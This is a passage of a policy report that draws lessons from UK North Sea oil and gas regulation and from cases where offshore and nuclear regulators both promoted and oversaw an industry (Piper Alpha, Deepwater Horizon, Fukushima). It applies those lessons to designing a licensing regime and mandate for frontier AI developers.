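| Sale | Permission to transfer the licence | Refuse the transfer |
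| Closure | Consent to plug its wells | Order the company to plug them, and advise ministers on its plan for removing the platform |

The NSTA did not always have enough control over sales, because a buyer could acquire the whole company that held a licence, leaving the licence in the same name. In 2022 ministers proposed to let the NSTA block undesirable changes of control before they happened, as Energy Voice's *Energy Security Bill delivers new powers on CCUS, hydrogen and decom* reported. AI developers raise the same problem, because an investor could gain control of a licensed developer without the licence changing hands.

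A licence to explore and drill for oil and gas does not guarantee permission to produce them. The developers of the Rosebank oil field, west of Shetland, won approval in 2023, but a Scottish court overturned it in January 2025 because the environmental assessment had not properly accounted for emissions from burning the oil and gas. They have already spent more than £2 billion and are still waiting for a new decision, according to UA.News' *UK Parliament receives bill to ban new North Sea licenses*, which draws on an OilPrice article. The government can still refuse, but a refusal becomes more contentious as the developers spend more. A regulator that wants to remain free to refuse should therefore require approval before the expensive stage begins, which for a frontier AI developer probably means before a large training run.

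The government introduced its Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026. The Bill would remove the NSTA's power to grant new petroleum licences, though "Transitional Energy Certificates" would let existing licensees exploit reserves close to their fields, as Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026) explains. By early December the Bill had reached its second reading, the first main debate in the Commons, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system*.

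The NSTA would still be able to refuse consent to large projects. *NSTA Overview 2026* (2026) lists 14 projects moving towards consent decisions, with a total investment of £10 billion, or about £700 million each on average. None of them can produce oil or gas until they receive consent.

### What companies must keep and hand over

The NSTA can't judge a development plan without knowing roughly what the company knows about the rock. The Act therefore lets ministers require companies to keep specified information and physical samples, even after their licences end. Each company must appoint a coordinator to monitor whether it meets its data duties.

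The NSTA can also demand petroleum-related information by written notice, even when it does not suspect a breach. A company can withhold legally privileged material, but it cannot withhold information because it is commercially secret. The company can appeal only on the grounds that the notice exceeds the NSTA's powers or sets an unreasonable deadline. The NSTA uses this power routinely. The North Sea Transition Authority's *Notice pursuant to Energy Act 2016 section 34(1)(a)* (2026) is a single notice addressed on 29 January 2026 to every company that the rules cover.

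Data can easily be lost when a company leaves. Before a licence expires or changes hands, the company must agree a plan with the NSTA for its information and samples. If they can't agree, the NSTA can write the plan itself. This duty does not apply when control of the licensee or the operator of the field changes, although the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero says these events carry the highest risk of data loss.

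The Act also lets the NSTA join meetings where at least two regulated companies discuss relevant business. These meetings are common in the North Sea because several companies usually share a field. The company that arranges the meeting must normally give the NSTA 14 days' notice and send it the same papers as everyone else. The NSTA's representative can take part but cannot vote. If nobody from the NSTA attends, the company must send it a written summary of the meeting and its decisions.

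Most of the information the NSTA collects is confidential at first, but the NSTA can share it with ministers, tax officials, the competition authority and safety regulators to help them do their own jobs. Ministers decide by regulation when each kind of data can become public. They must weigh the benefit to the industry against the risk that the company won't have had a reasonable time to use its own data, and the risk that early publication will discourage companies from collecting data. In 2025 ministers brought forward the release date for data from oil and gas wells.

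The NSTA publishes much of this material in the National Data Repository, an online archive it launched in 2019. Old petroleum data made the first carbon storage licensing round possible. Companies and researchers have also used it to plan offshore wind farms, assess a depleted Irish Sea gas field for gas storage and study possible sites for radioactive waste. Reusing data can save a company the cost of a survey, even when the data come from another company's failed search for oil.

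### From a warning to the loss of a licence

Under the *Energy Act 2016*, the NSTA can punish a company that breaks a licence condition, fails to follow the regulator's published strategy or ignores a requirement such as a data notice. A company that hides information therefore risks the same penalties as one that breaks a licence condition, including the loss of its licence.

The NSTA must first send a warning that describes the breach and gives the company time to respond. The official who then decides cannot have been directly involved in establishing the evidence. There are four possible sanctions:

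- An enforcement notice orders the company to comply by a certain date, and can set out how.
- A financial penalty notice imposes a fine of up to £1 million for each breach, even when several companies share the blame.
- An operator removal notice makes the licence holder replace the company that runs the field.
- A revocation notice takes the licence away, with at least 28 days' warning.

A company can appeal a sanction to a tribunal, and the sanction has no effect until the tribunal decides. A company that loses its licence keeps the duties that came with it, so it must still pay to plug its wells.

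The £1 million cap has not changed since 2016, although ministers could have raised it to £5 million by regulation, without a new Act. The government now plans to raise it to £5 million, with a power to go to £10 million. Ministers can't be relied on to update a cap just because the law allows it, so an AI statute would need a cap that rises automatically or a duty to review it.

The Act also prevents the NSTA from revoking a licence that it would no longer have the power to grant. Parliament presumably wrote this rule for licences that Scottish or Welsh ministers now control. But the Energy Independence Bill would end the NSTA's power to grant any new petroleum licence. Unless the Bill also changes the rule, the NSTA could then, if the Act is read literally, no longer revoke existing licences or remove their operators. An AI law could create the same problem if Parliament paused new licences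 after an accident, which is when a regulator might most need to revoke an existing one.

### What the NSTA has done with its powers

From the start of 2021 to the 2026 review, the NSTA imposed £1.4 million in fines for flaring and venting breaches. It has toughened its approach, and since January 2025 it has treated £500,000 as the starting point for such fines. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero also describes a sanction against a company that closed a well without consent, but mentions no revoked licence.

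The NSTA has made little use of some of its powers. It resolved no disputes during the review period and never formally used its right to attend meetings. Its officials informally joined some meetings where a joint venture was in trouble, and the companies then resolved the problems without formal enforcement. The power to demand documents proved much more useful, and the department calls it essential to the NSTA's enforcement cases.

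No company has ever appealed against an NSTA decision. The department suggests this may mean the procedures are fair, but also points to the NSTA's relatively low fines. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since a company might spend more on lawyers than it could save. The department is responsible for the NSTA, so its generally favourable review is not an independent audit.

Greenhouse gas emissions from production fell by 34% between 2018 and 2024, and flaring fell by 51%, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *North Sea Future Plan* (2025). Oil and gas production was also declining, so the regulator can't be credited with the full reductions.

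The NSTA has had much more trouble getting companies to plug old wells. This work accounts for around half the cost of closing down the North Sea's oil and gas infrastructure, and many companies are putting it off. The NSTA wrote to them several times over a few years before it opened its first investigation into missed deadlines, in 2024. That investigation was still unfinished when the department published its review in April 2026. The estimated cost of the whole clean-up has risen to £44 billion, which is 11% more than in 2022 after adjusting for inflation. The target was a 10% cut by the end of 2028. Delay is only one possible reason for the increase, and the NSTA also blames higher rig prices and competition for equipment.

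Incentives explain much of this record. A company that wants to develop a field needs the NSTA's next approval, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. A company with an exhausted field may not want anything else from the NSTA, and every year of delay keeps money in its account. Fines do little to change this, because the maximum of £1 million is about 0.05% of what Rosebank's developers have already spent.

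The government's plans suggest that it sees gaps in the powers of the North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA). It wants enforceable milestones for plugging wells, and it wants the NSTA to be able to take financial security from companies that miss them or whose wells date from before 2009. The NSTA would also get an explicit right to withhold consent from companies whose plans don't fit its objectives, a clearer test of whether a company is fit to hold a licence, and possibly the power to impose binding decisions in disputes. These changes depend on legislation. Bevan Brittan's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) lists a stronger NSTA among the Bill's measures.

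### What carries over to AI developers

Of the NSTA's methods, staged approval transfers best to AI regulation. A frontier model also passes through stages, from training to internal use to public release, and a regulator could require a separate approval before each one. But an oil field takes years to develop and a drilling rig is hard to hide, whereas a developer can start using a new model internally the day it finishes training, without anyone outside the company noticing. An AI regulator would therefore depend much more than the NSTA does on companies notifying it promptly and honestly.

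An AI regulator could also use work programmes. The NSTA lets a company propose the work it will do and then holds the company to it. Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks in which they promise to test for dangerous capabilities. A licence could make those promises binding without officials having to invent every test, although companies would then have a reason to promise less.

The duties to keep records, name a responsible person and hand over documents on request would need little change. The rules on publication would be harder to adapt. A geological survey is safe to publish and stays useful for decades, because the rock stays the same whatever people know about it. A detailed report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen could be dangerous to publish however old it is, while a report on the model's ordinary reliability might be out of date within months. Parliament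 could use the NSTA's system of fixed release dates for incident reports and safety test results, but it would need to add the risk of misuse to the factors that ministers weigh.

A right to attend meetings between regulated companies would miss most of the important decisions in AI. Oil companies share fields, so they make important decisions in joint meetings, but AI developers mostly decide on their own whether to release a model. An AI regulator would need access to a developer's internal safety reviews, which is a more intrusive power. The NSTA's experience suggests that the regulator might seldom use that power formally, and that a right to see the papers could be more useful than attending the meetings.

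Sanctions would need more change than anything except publication. The NSTA's fines and orders to comply are both suspended during an appeal. This is reasonable for fines, which can be paid later, but if an AI regulator's orders were suspended too, a developer told to stop using a dangerous model could keep using it until the tribunal ruled. Under British workplace safety law, an inspector's ban on a dangerous activity stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal lifts it. An AI regulator would need a similar emergency power, with far less than 28 days' warning.

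Revoking a licence would also be harder for an AI regulator. When several companies hold a petroleum licence, the NSTA can expel one and let the others keep working. It can also have the operator replaced while the field's owners stay the same. A frontier developer usually owns and runs its own models, with nobody ready to take over. The regulator would therefore need milder sanctions, such as suspending permission to train the next model while the current one stays available.

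### What the licence would have to offer

The most important difference is that the state owns the petroleum. A company cannot lawfully extract any without a licence, and that licence may be worth billions of pounds. An AI developer already has its staff, software and data, and it can buy or rent chips. Parliament could forbid it to train a frontier model without a licence, but the licence would only allow the developer to do what it was free to do before.

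An oil field can't be moved either, though oil companies can move their investment and do use this to put pressure on governments. Ithaca Energy owns 20% of Rosebank, and its chairman has said that a refusal would probably end the company's investment in Britain. Ithaca is also committing $860 million to offshore oil assets in Canada, according to Head Topics' *UK Ban on New North Sea Licenses Stalls Rosebank Project*. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that its owner could copy to a data centre in another country.

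Moving a whole AI company would be much harder than copying its files. Its researchers have homes and families, its data centres stay where they are and most of its customers expect it to obey the law. The threat to leave is also much weaker against the United States than against Britain. Most leading developers are American, and a company that left would still want advanced chips designed in America, whose export the US government can block. A small country that licensed developers on its own would have far less leverage over them.

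Governments have several things they could withhold from a developer without a licence, or offer to one that has it.

Market access is the most widely available form of leverage. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and age checks. This suggests that even a medium-sized market can get a developer to make modest changes, though it doesn't show that such a market could win major concessions. In 2024 Meta decided to withhold its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation there. A ban on sales also doesn't restrict models that a developer trains and uses privately abroad.

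Computing power is the closest equivalent to an oil field, because large data centres are expensive, visible and fixed in place. A government could ban data centres from hosting frontier training runs by unlicensed developers. This would let the regulator intervene before a model existed, which a ban on sales can't do. The data centre's owner would also give the regulator a second source of information, unless the developer owns the data centre, as Google often does.

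Governments could also offer developers an early connection to the electricity grid. Large data centres need one, and connections are in short supply in Britain. Travers Smith reports that a reform of the connections queue has pushed many projects back instead of bringing them forward. An early connection might be worth a great deal to a developer, and only public authorities can reorganise the queue. The NSTA's trouble with old wells suggests that if the benefit arrives only once, the regulator's influence may fade as soon as the power is on. The connection would therefore have to depend on the developer keeping its licence.

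**Public contracts** need the least new law, because a government can refuse to buy from unlicensed developers. Thomas's plan for an industry body uses them as a stopgap until Congress acts. But a department that already relies on a model may be reluctant to give it up.

**Liability protection** is also something only the state can give, and a public regulator could offer licensees the kind that Ball proposed for developers certified by a private auditor. But people harmed by a licensed model would lose some of their right to compensation. The petroleum regime is much less generous to companies, which keep their clean-up duties even after they lose their licences. A law that protected AI developers from lawsuits would at least need to exclude harm caused by breaches of the licence, because otherwise it would weaken one of the developers' main reasons to comply.

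For the United States, a ban on unlicensed training, backed by checks at data centres, would probably be enough because so many of the developers, chips and customers are within its reach. Britain has fewer options because, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, most of the other leading developers could serve British customers from abroad or give them up. Britain would be in a stronger position if it agreed common licence conditions with the EU, because a developer that refused them would lose both markets.

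## Keeping industry promotion apart from safety oversight

The North Sea Transition Authority's main legal duty is to maximise the economic recovery of oil and gas, but it does not regulate workers' safety. British ministers took safety regulation away from the energy department after a platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. Several other countries later separated safety regulation from industry promotion, usually after a disaster, though the United States partly reversed its separation in July 2026. A government designing a frontier AI regulator must also decide whether the body that polices safety should have a promotional mandate, which is a legal duty or political instruction to help an industry grow.

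### How a promotional mandate weakens safety work

An agency that has to both bring in revenue from an industry and prevent accidents has a conflict of interest, even if its officials are honest. Its director can report the revenue every quarter, but nobody can count the accidents that inspectors prevented. Politicians will notice a fall in revenue within months, while a decline in the quality of inspections may go unnoticed for a decade. Inspections are therefore easier to cut when money is short, and ambitious staff have good reason to work on the revenue side.

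Approval deadlines make this worse. An official can approve an application just by signing it, but refusing one means writing down reasons, answering the company's objections and perhaps explaining the delay to a minister. Deadlines are fair to applicants when the agency has enough people to do the checks, but an understaffed agency can meet them only by checking less.

An agency may also be slow to find fault with a project it encouraged. If it shuts down a platform it licensed, it admits a mistake and lowers its own production figures.

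Regulators still have to trade safety against output when promotion and oversight are separated, but separation changes who makes that trade-off and whether anyone else can see it. In a combined agency, the director can settle a dispute between promotion and safety officials in a private meeting. If the safety officials work for another body, a minister who wants a different decision has to overrule them, which usually leaves a record.

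### Piper Alpha

In the 1980s Britain's Department of Energy licensed and promoted North Sea oil production, and it also inspected the platforms. A committee chaired by J. H. Burgoyne reviewed this arrangement in 1980, and most of its members thought that, on balance, safety oversight should stay with the department.

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform run by the American company Occidental. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen blamed poor communication and weak management. The department had inspected the platform regularly and had prosecuted Occidental over a death in 1987 that involved the permit system for maintenance work. Occidental was fined, but failings in the same system probably contributed to the disaster a year later. According to the ministerial statement and debate in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, Cullen thought the department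 had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety as a whole.

Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, told MPs that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. He quoted Cullen's view that the inspectors were "inadequately trained, guided and led". John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980 and that he had raised their pay by 23% to attract more. The two men were presumably counting different staff.

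Cullen recommended a single offshore safety regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated dangerous factories on land. The industry's trade association had asked the inquiry for a single regulator (*Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. Ministers planned to transfer responsibility from the energy secretary to the employment secretary in April 1991 (Hansard, 1991). HSE created a division that dealt only with offshore safety, which Barrell (1992) described as a principal recommendation of the report.

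Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for separation than its reputation suggests. Energy Voice notes that some people saw the department's joint role as a conflict of interest. But Wakeham told MPs that Cullen had not based his recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own department, though he published the report the same day, so MPs could check what he said. A shortage of inspectors could arise because production had crowded out safety without anybody deciding that it should, or because oil companies paid engineers better than the government did. The case mainly supports having a specialist regulator with enough staff.

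HSE later merged the division into a larger energy division, and the RMT union complained that this undermined Cullen's reform, according to Energy Voice.

### The Minerals Management Service

Promotion played a much clearer role in the American case. In the early 1980s a federal commission found that the US Geological Survey was failing to collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas royalties. In 1982 the interior secretary, James Watt, set up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to collect them properly. MMS also leased the seabed to oil companies, reviewed their plans, issued drilling permits and inspected their rigs. By 2010 it was bringing in about $13 billion a year, or 95% of the Interior Department's revenue.

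On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a "built-in incentive" to promote drilling, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. A 1978 law told the government to develop offshore oil quickly and protect people and the environment, but MMS had little guidance on how to balance the two. Politicians wanted lease revenue, and companies wanted more access and faster permits. The law gave officials only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

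The commission describes two cases in which industry objections delayed or stopped a safety measure. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to run a documented safety management system that also covered their contractors, but it did not adopt the rule until September 2010, five months after the explosion. MMS also proposed that companies report more accident data, but gave up when the White House budget office agreed with the industry about the cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The US had the highest reported death rate among comparable offshore countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies were not reporting all injuries.

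Much of the pressure came from outside MMS. Christopher Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, counted the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 dealt substantially with regulation, but between 1996 and 2009 only one did, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Public opinion also shifted, from favoring environmental protection over economic growth by almost four to one in 1990 to favoring growth by 15 percentage points by early 2010. A separate safety agency would have faced the same Congress and voters, though it would not have had revenue of its own to protect.

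Ken Salazar, Obama's interior secretary, ordered the break-up of MMS within a month of the explosion. By late 2011, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected revenue. The commission called this a significant improvement but wanted an independent safety agency within the department, because safety officials were still exposed to pressure for production and revenue.

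Carrigan thinks the break-up was largely symbolic, because he found that it did little to change how the staff worked together. The revenue staff already worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff on the Gulf coast. Before the spill, most would-be reformers had wanted to combine more of the department's oil and gas work, mainly to collect royalties better. Public attention also faded quickly. Staff of MMS or its successors testified at 14 hearings in 2010 and at five in 2012.

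On 10 July 2026 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, reversed this division by signing an order that recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration and left revenue collection separate. According to the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, having two bureaus meant two sets of executives and computer systems for people who shared a mission and often a building. The department also argues that companies' operational failures were the main causes of the 2010 disaster, and that the safety rules adopted since then remain in force.

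The complaint about duplication is reasonable, but the argument about causes is weaker. BP, Halliburton and Transocean did make the immediate mistakes, but the commission's criticism of MMS was that industry pressure had delayed rules meant to catch such mistakes. The safeguards that the department now lists include the compulsory safety management system, which MMS had failed to introduce for years. The department also expects the merger to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, so the new body starts with an instruction to promote the industry.

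Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to examine whether the merger would weaken oversight (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Critics say the merger reverses key reforms (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Salazar had separated the agencies by departmental order, so Burgum needed only another order to reunite them.

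### Norway and Australia

Norway separated oil resource management from safety oversight without a disaster to prompt it. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate did both until January 2004, when the government moved the safety staff into a new Petroleum Safety Authority, which answered to the labour ministry. The directorate continued to manage resources and answer to the petroleum ministry. Carrigan notes that concern about conflicts of interest led other major offshore countries to separate leasing from safety well before the US did.

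A regulator without a promotional duty can still be too trusting, as Norway's new authority sometimes was. In 2019 the country's auditor general criticised it for not checking well enough that companies had fixed the problems it found, and for failing to use stronger measures when they were needed.

Australia set up a national offshore safety authority in 2005, but state and territory departments kept some related duties, including oversight of how companies designed and sealed their wells. On 3 June 2008 a gas pipeline ruptured and exploded in Western Australia. Ministers asked an expert panel to examine how safety and equipment were regulated, and later asked it to examine how the agencies dealt with one another as well. The Australian Government (2009) published the panel's report in June 2009.

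Two months later the Montara well blew out in the Timor Sea and leaked for about ten weeks. The Northern Territory's resources department, which also worked to develop the territory's resource industries, had approved the well's construction. A separate inquiry found that the department had done too little to check the company's work. By 2012 Australia had made one national regulator responsible for safety, well integrity and environmental management, and had assigned another body to administer oil and gas titles.

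Before Montara, Australia had a separate safety regulator, but another body made the most important decision. An AI law could leave a similar gap if an independent body tested models before release while a department focused on economic growth decided whether companies could use them internally.

### The NSTA's economic duty

When Parliament gave the NSTA its economic duty, it left environmental regulation with ministers, as Natural Gas World reported at the time, and HSE remained responsible for workers' safety. A company whose field the NSTA has approved must still satisfy HSE, so NSTA officials can push for production without also deciding whether a platform is safe.

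The NSTA has to handle a conflict between production and emissions. Its 2021 strategy requires companies to secure the maximum value of economically recoverable petroleum and, in doing so, to take appropriate steps towards net zero. Ministers plan to replace the NSTA's single objective with three "balanced" ones, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The NSTA would have to maximise the economic value of offshore activity to society, help ministers meet climate targets and consider workers, communities and supply chains. Out-Law News, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists the duty to workers and communities among the changes in the Energy Independence Bill. Until the Bill becomes law, the NSTA works under its existing strategy.

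Objectives that have to be balanced against each other give a regulator a lot of freedom and little guidance. If a new field might bring in billions of pounds but raise emissions, the NSTA could cite one objective to approve it or another to refuse it. This is tolerable because HSE handles the risk of explosions separately. An AI regulator told to balance "safety, innovation and growth" would have no separate body handling safety.

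### Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. By the early 1970s critics thought development was crowding out safety. The U.S. Senate's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a committee report on the bill to divide the agency, compared the agency's budgets for regulation and development with the growth of the industry. Congress passed the bill that year, moving research and development to a new energy agency and licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

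Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators found that some of the old agency's promotional outlook had survived in the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Congress had changed the regulator's legal purpose, but many of its staff had learned their jobs at the old agency.

Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2011 an official panel confirmed that the agency had asked power companies to bring supporters to public meetings about nuclear projects. Before the Fukushima accident in March of that year, the agency knew that a large enough tsunami could cut off the plant's power, but it did not order the operator to prepare for one. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government,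 the regulators and the operator. In 2012 Japan set up a new regulator under the environment ministry.

### When a safety regulator is too cautious

More than a decade after Fukushima, most of the reactors that Japan had before the accident had not restarted. Local opposition, court cases, the cost of upgrades and much stricter safety reviews all contributed. Meanwhile, Japan burned more imported gas and coal, which also harm people.

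The main complaint against bodies that look only at safety is that their officials have too much reason to delay. An official who approves a dangerous reactor may lose their job. One who delays a safe reactor will probably hear only from the company, because the people who would have had cleaner air or cheaper electricity don't know what they have missed. Asking for another study is therefore nearly always the safer choice for the official. Promotional agencies err in the opposite direction, also because their officials give too much weight to whatever their critics can see.

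Critics of the NRC point out that hardly any reactors have been both licensed and built from scratch since it opened. The NRC is only partly responsible, because construction costs, high interest rates and weak growth in electricity demand also discouraged companies from building.

Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. President Trump went further in May 2025, when he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider how it judges the risk from low doses of radiation, and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners.

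Congress's change is easier to defend than Trump's. A regulator that must avoid unnecessary limits can still refuse an unsafe reactor, because a limit that prevents an accident is necessary. Trump's fixed deadline, combined with a threat to commissioners' jobs, recreates much of the pressure that weakened MMS. It is too early to tell whether either change has made reactors cheaper or less safe.

Britain has had a similar argument. The government asked the economist John Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, to propose ways of regulating that would improve delivery "without compromising safety". Out-Law News (2025) reported that his Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce called Britain the most expensive country in the world for nuclear projects and made 47 recommendations. The taskforce blamed much of this on "fragmented and duplicative oversight". It wanted a single commission to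 make the final decision on major projects after hearing from regulators and industry in public. Ministers promised a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May 2026 to help build reactors faster, according to Cooper (2026), in *North Sea license and onshore fracking bans to be enshrined*.

An overcautious AI regulator could do similar damage. Delaying a model by six months might also delay medical research, or tools that hospitals could use against hackers. Parliament or Congress could require the regulator to decide by a set date or explain in public why it needs longer. It could also require an annual estimate of the benefits the public lost because of refusals and delays. Neither measure would give the regulator a stake in the industry's growth. A missed date should never count as approval, because a company could then gain approval by submitting its evidence late.

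### Limits of the evidence

Most of these cases are well known because there was a major accident. Investigators rarely write long reports about agencies that combine promotion with safety oversight and have no such accident. To measure the effect of separation properly, researchers would have to compare combined and separate agencies over many years, including uneventful ones.

The MMS case shows that a short safety record can be misleading. Carrigan reports that US offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil between 1975 and 2009, down from more than 430,000 in the previous ten years. MMS was in charge for most of that later period. In 2009, anyone judging the agency by its spill record would have thought that its combined structure worked well.

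The reforms also changed several things at once. After Deepwater Horizon, the Obama administration asked for $66 million in extra budget authority for the offshore agencies, 36% more than its original request, and for higher inspection fees. It also tightened the rules on well design and the equipment that prevents blowouts. Britain moved safety oversight to HSE and introduced safety cases at the same time, which required operators to show how they would control major hazards. If offshore work became safer afterwards, the new structure might explain little of the improvement.

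Removing a regulator's duty to promote an industry does not guarantee independent oversight. Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel in 1996, but the agency still relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to certify the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

There is stronger evidence for how the conflict between promotion and oversight operates than for its effect on accident rates. Investigators found particular safety rules that MMS failed to adopt and particular warnings that Japanese officials did not act on. These findings are enough to justify separating the two functions when that is easy to do. It is easier for a new AI regulator than it was for MMS, which had leasing offices, royalty systems and staff to divide.

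### Promotion and safety in AI policy

The US government's AI testing centre sits in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. When Commerce reorganised the centre in June 2025, it told the centre to test models for national security risks and also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks can conflict, because finding a serious flaw in an American model could give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it. The conflict does limited harm today because the centre doesn't decide whether to license models. It would matter much more if Congress made the centre the core of a licensing body.

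Export controls on chips bring the government even closer to MMS's position. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, and that the US would take 25% of the proceeds. Commerce decides on the export licences, so the government both judges whether a sale is safe and earns money if it goes ahead.

In Britain the pressure comes mostly through general economic policy. Under the Deregulation Act 2015, many regulators must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". This growth duty does not require regulators to put growth first, and official guidance says it does not excuse companies that break the rules. But ministers decide by order which regulatory functions it covers, so they could extend it to an AI regulator after Parliament had debated that regulator's mandate.

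Ministers also endorsed stronger ideas in January 2025, when they accepted all 50 recommendations in an AI plan by the technology investor Matt Clifford. He wanted regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation, using measures such as how quickly they decided on licences. He suggested that, if this failed, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could issue trial licences overriding existing regulators' rules. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Out-Law News' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*, warned that a regulator that chose to protect people's rights could find itself "sidelined and overridden". Clifford proposed starting with small trials, and his plan covered AI products in general rather than frontier licensing. Still, a regulator that has to report how fast it grants licences, but not how many dangerous models it stops, has an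 incentive to grant them quickly.

The British department that sponsors AISI also seeks investment from the companies whose models AISI tests. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres and sharing technical information with AISI. The agreement was not improper, and AISI has no power to refuse licences. If it had that power, an official who recommended refusing OpenAI permission to train a model would report to ministers who wanted the company to invest in data centres.

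Ministers can put pressure on a regulator without changing its duties. In January 2025 the British government replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former Amazon executive because it wanted the authority to do more for growth. A well-drafted mandate would not have prevented that, but a regulator's staff could cite it if a new chair asked them to treat a company leniently.

### Three ways to write the mandate

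A legislature could give the regulator no role in promoting the industry, let it promote the industry but require it to put safety first, or leave licensing with a department that promotes the industry and give an outside safety body a veto. Each option can be written as one sentence of statute, and the wording below is illustrative, not taken from any existing bill.

| Option | One sentence of statute | Main weakness |
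|---|---|---|
| Full separation | "The Authority's sole purpose is to protect the public from severe harm caused by frontier AI, and it shall have no function of promoting the AI industry." | The regulator may ignore the benefits that people lose when it refuses or delays a model |
| Ranked duties | "The Authority shall protect the public from severe harm caused by frontier AI and, so far as is consistent with that duty, shall promote the growth of the AI industry." | Growth is easier to measure, so it may come first in practice |
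| Outside veto | "The Secretary shall not grant a frontier AI licence unless the Safety Authority has certified that the licensed activity is acceptably safe." | The safety body may depend on the department for information, and has no say after the licence is granted |

Since 2023, Britain's two main financial regulators have had a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness, which ranks below main objectives such as protecting consumers and keeping banks sound. Ranking duties this way works best when the regulator can tell whether the two aims conflict. Bank supervisors have decades of data on how much capital a bank needs, but an AI regulator will often be unsure whether a model is dangerous. Officials who are unsure can easily persuade themselves that approving the model is consistent with safety.

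The outside veto resembles the arrangement in the North Sea, where a company has to satisfy both the NSTA and HSE. Oil regulation involves two bodies partly because the state owns the oil, and somebody has to decide who may extract it and on what terms. No government owns the capability of an AI model, so the only strong reason to license a frontier developer is to control risk. A second body would have little to do except promote the industry, which existing departments already do. The veto makes more sense as a fallback if Congress insists on putting licensing in Commerce. The safety body would then also need the power to suspend a licence and its own right to demand information from developers.

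Full separation is the best of the three options for a regime covering about five companies, provided that the law also guards against excessive caution. A second sentence could do this: "In exercising its functions, the Authority shall take account of the benefits that the public would lose through refusal or delay." The regulator would have to consider patients waiting for a new drug, but not a developer's share price or a minister's investment target. In Britain, the Act would also have to exempt the regulator from the growth duty, or ministers could later impose it by order.

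## Deciding which developers need a licence

Even a regulator with a single purpose needs a legal rule, called its perimeter, for deciding which companies it covers. If the perimeter is too wide, officials will spend their time on companies that pose little danger, and if it is too narrow, a dangerous developer can lawfully work without a licence. The thresholds in today's laws only decide who must publish safety documents, report incidents or undergo audits. A badly set threshold would do more damage in a licensing law, because a company wrongly covered by it could not lawfully train a model until it had permission.

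### Four tests

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and a regulator can check the estimate against a data centre's records. California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, while the EU's is ten times lower, at 10^25, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this.

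Counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a training run that crashed and had to restart from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its total might grow every day. A legislature can answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, and a developer near the threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps it below. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles one such question by adding any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model) to the original total.

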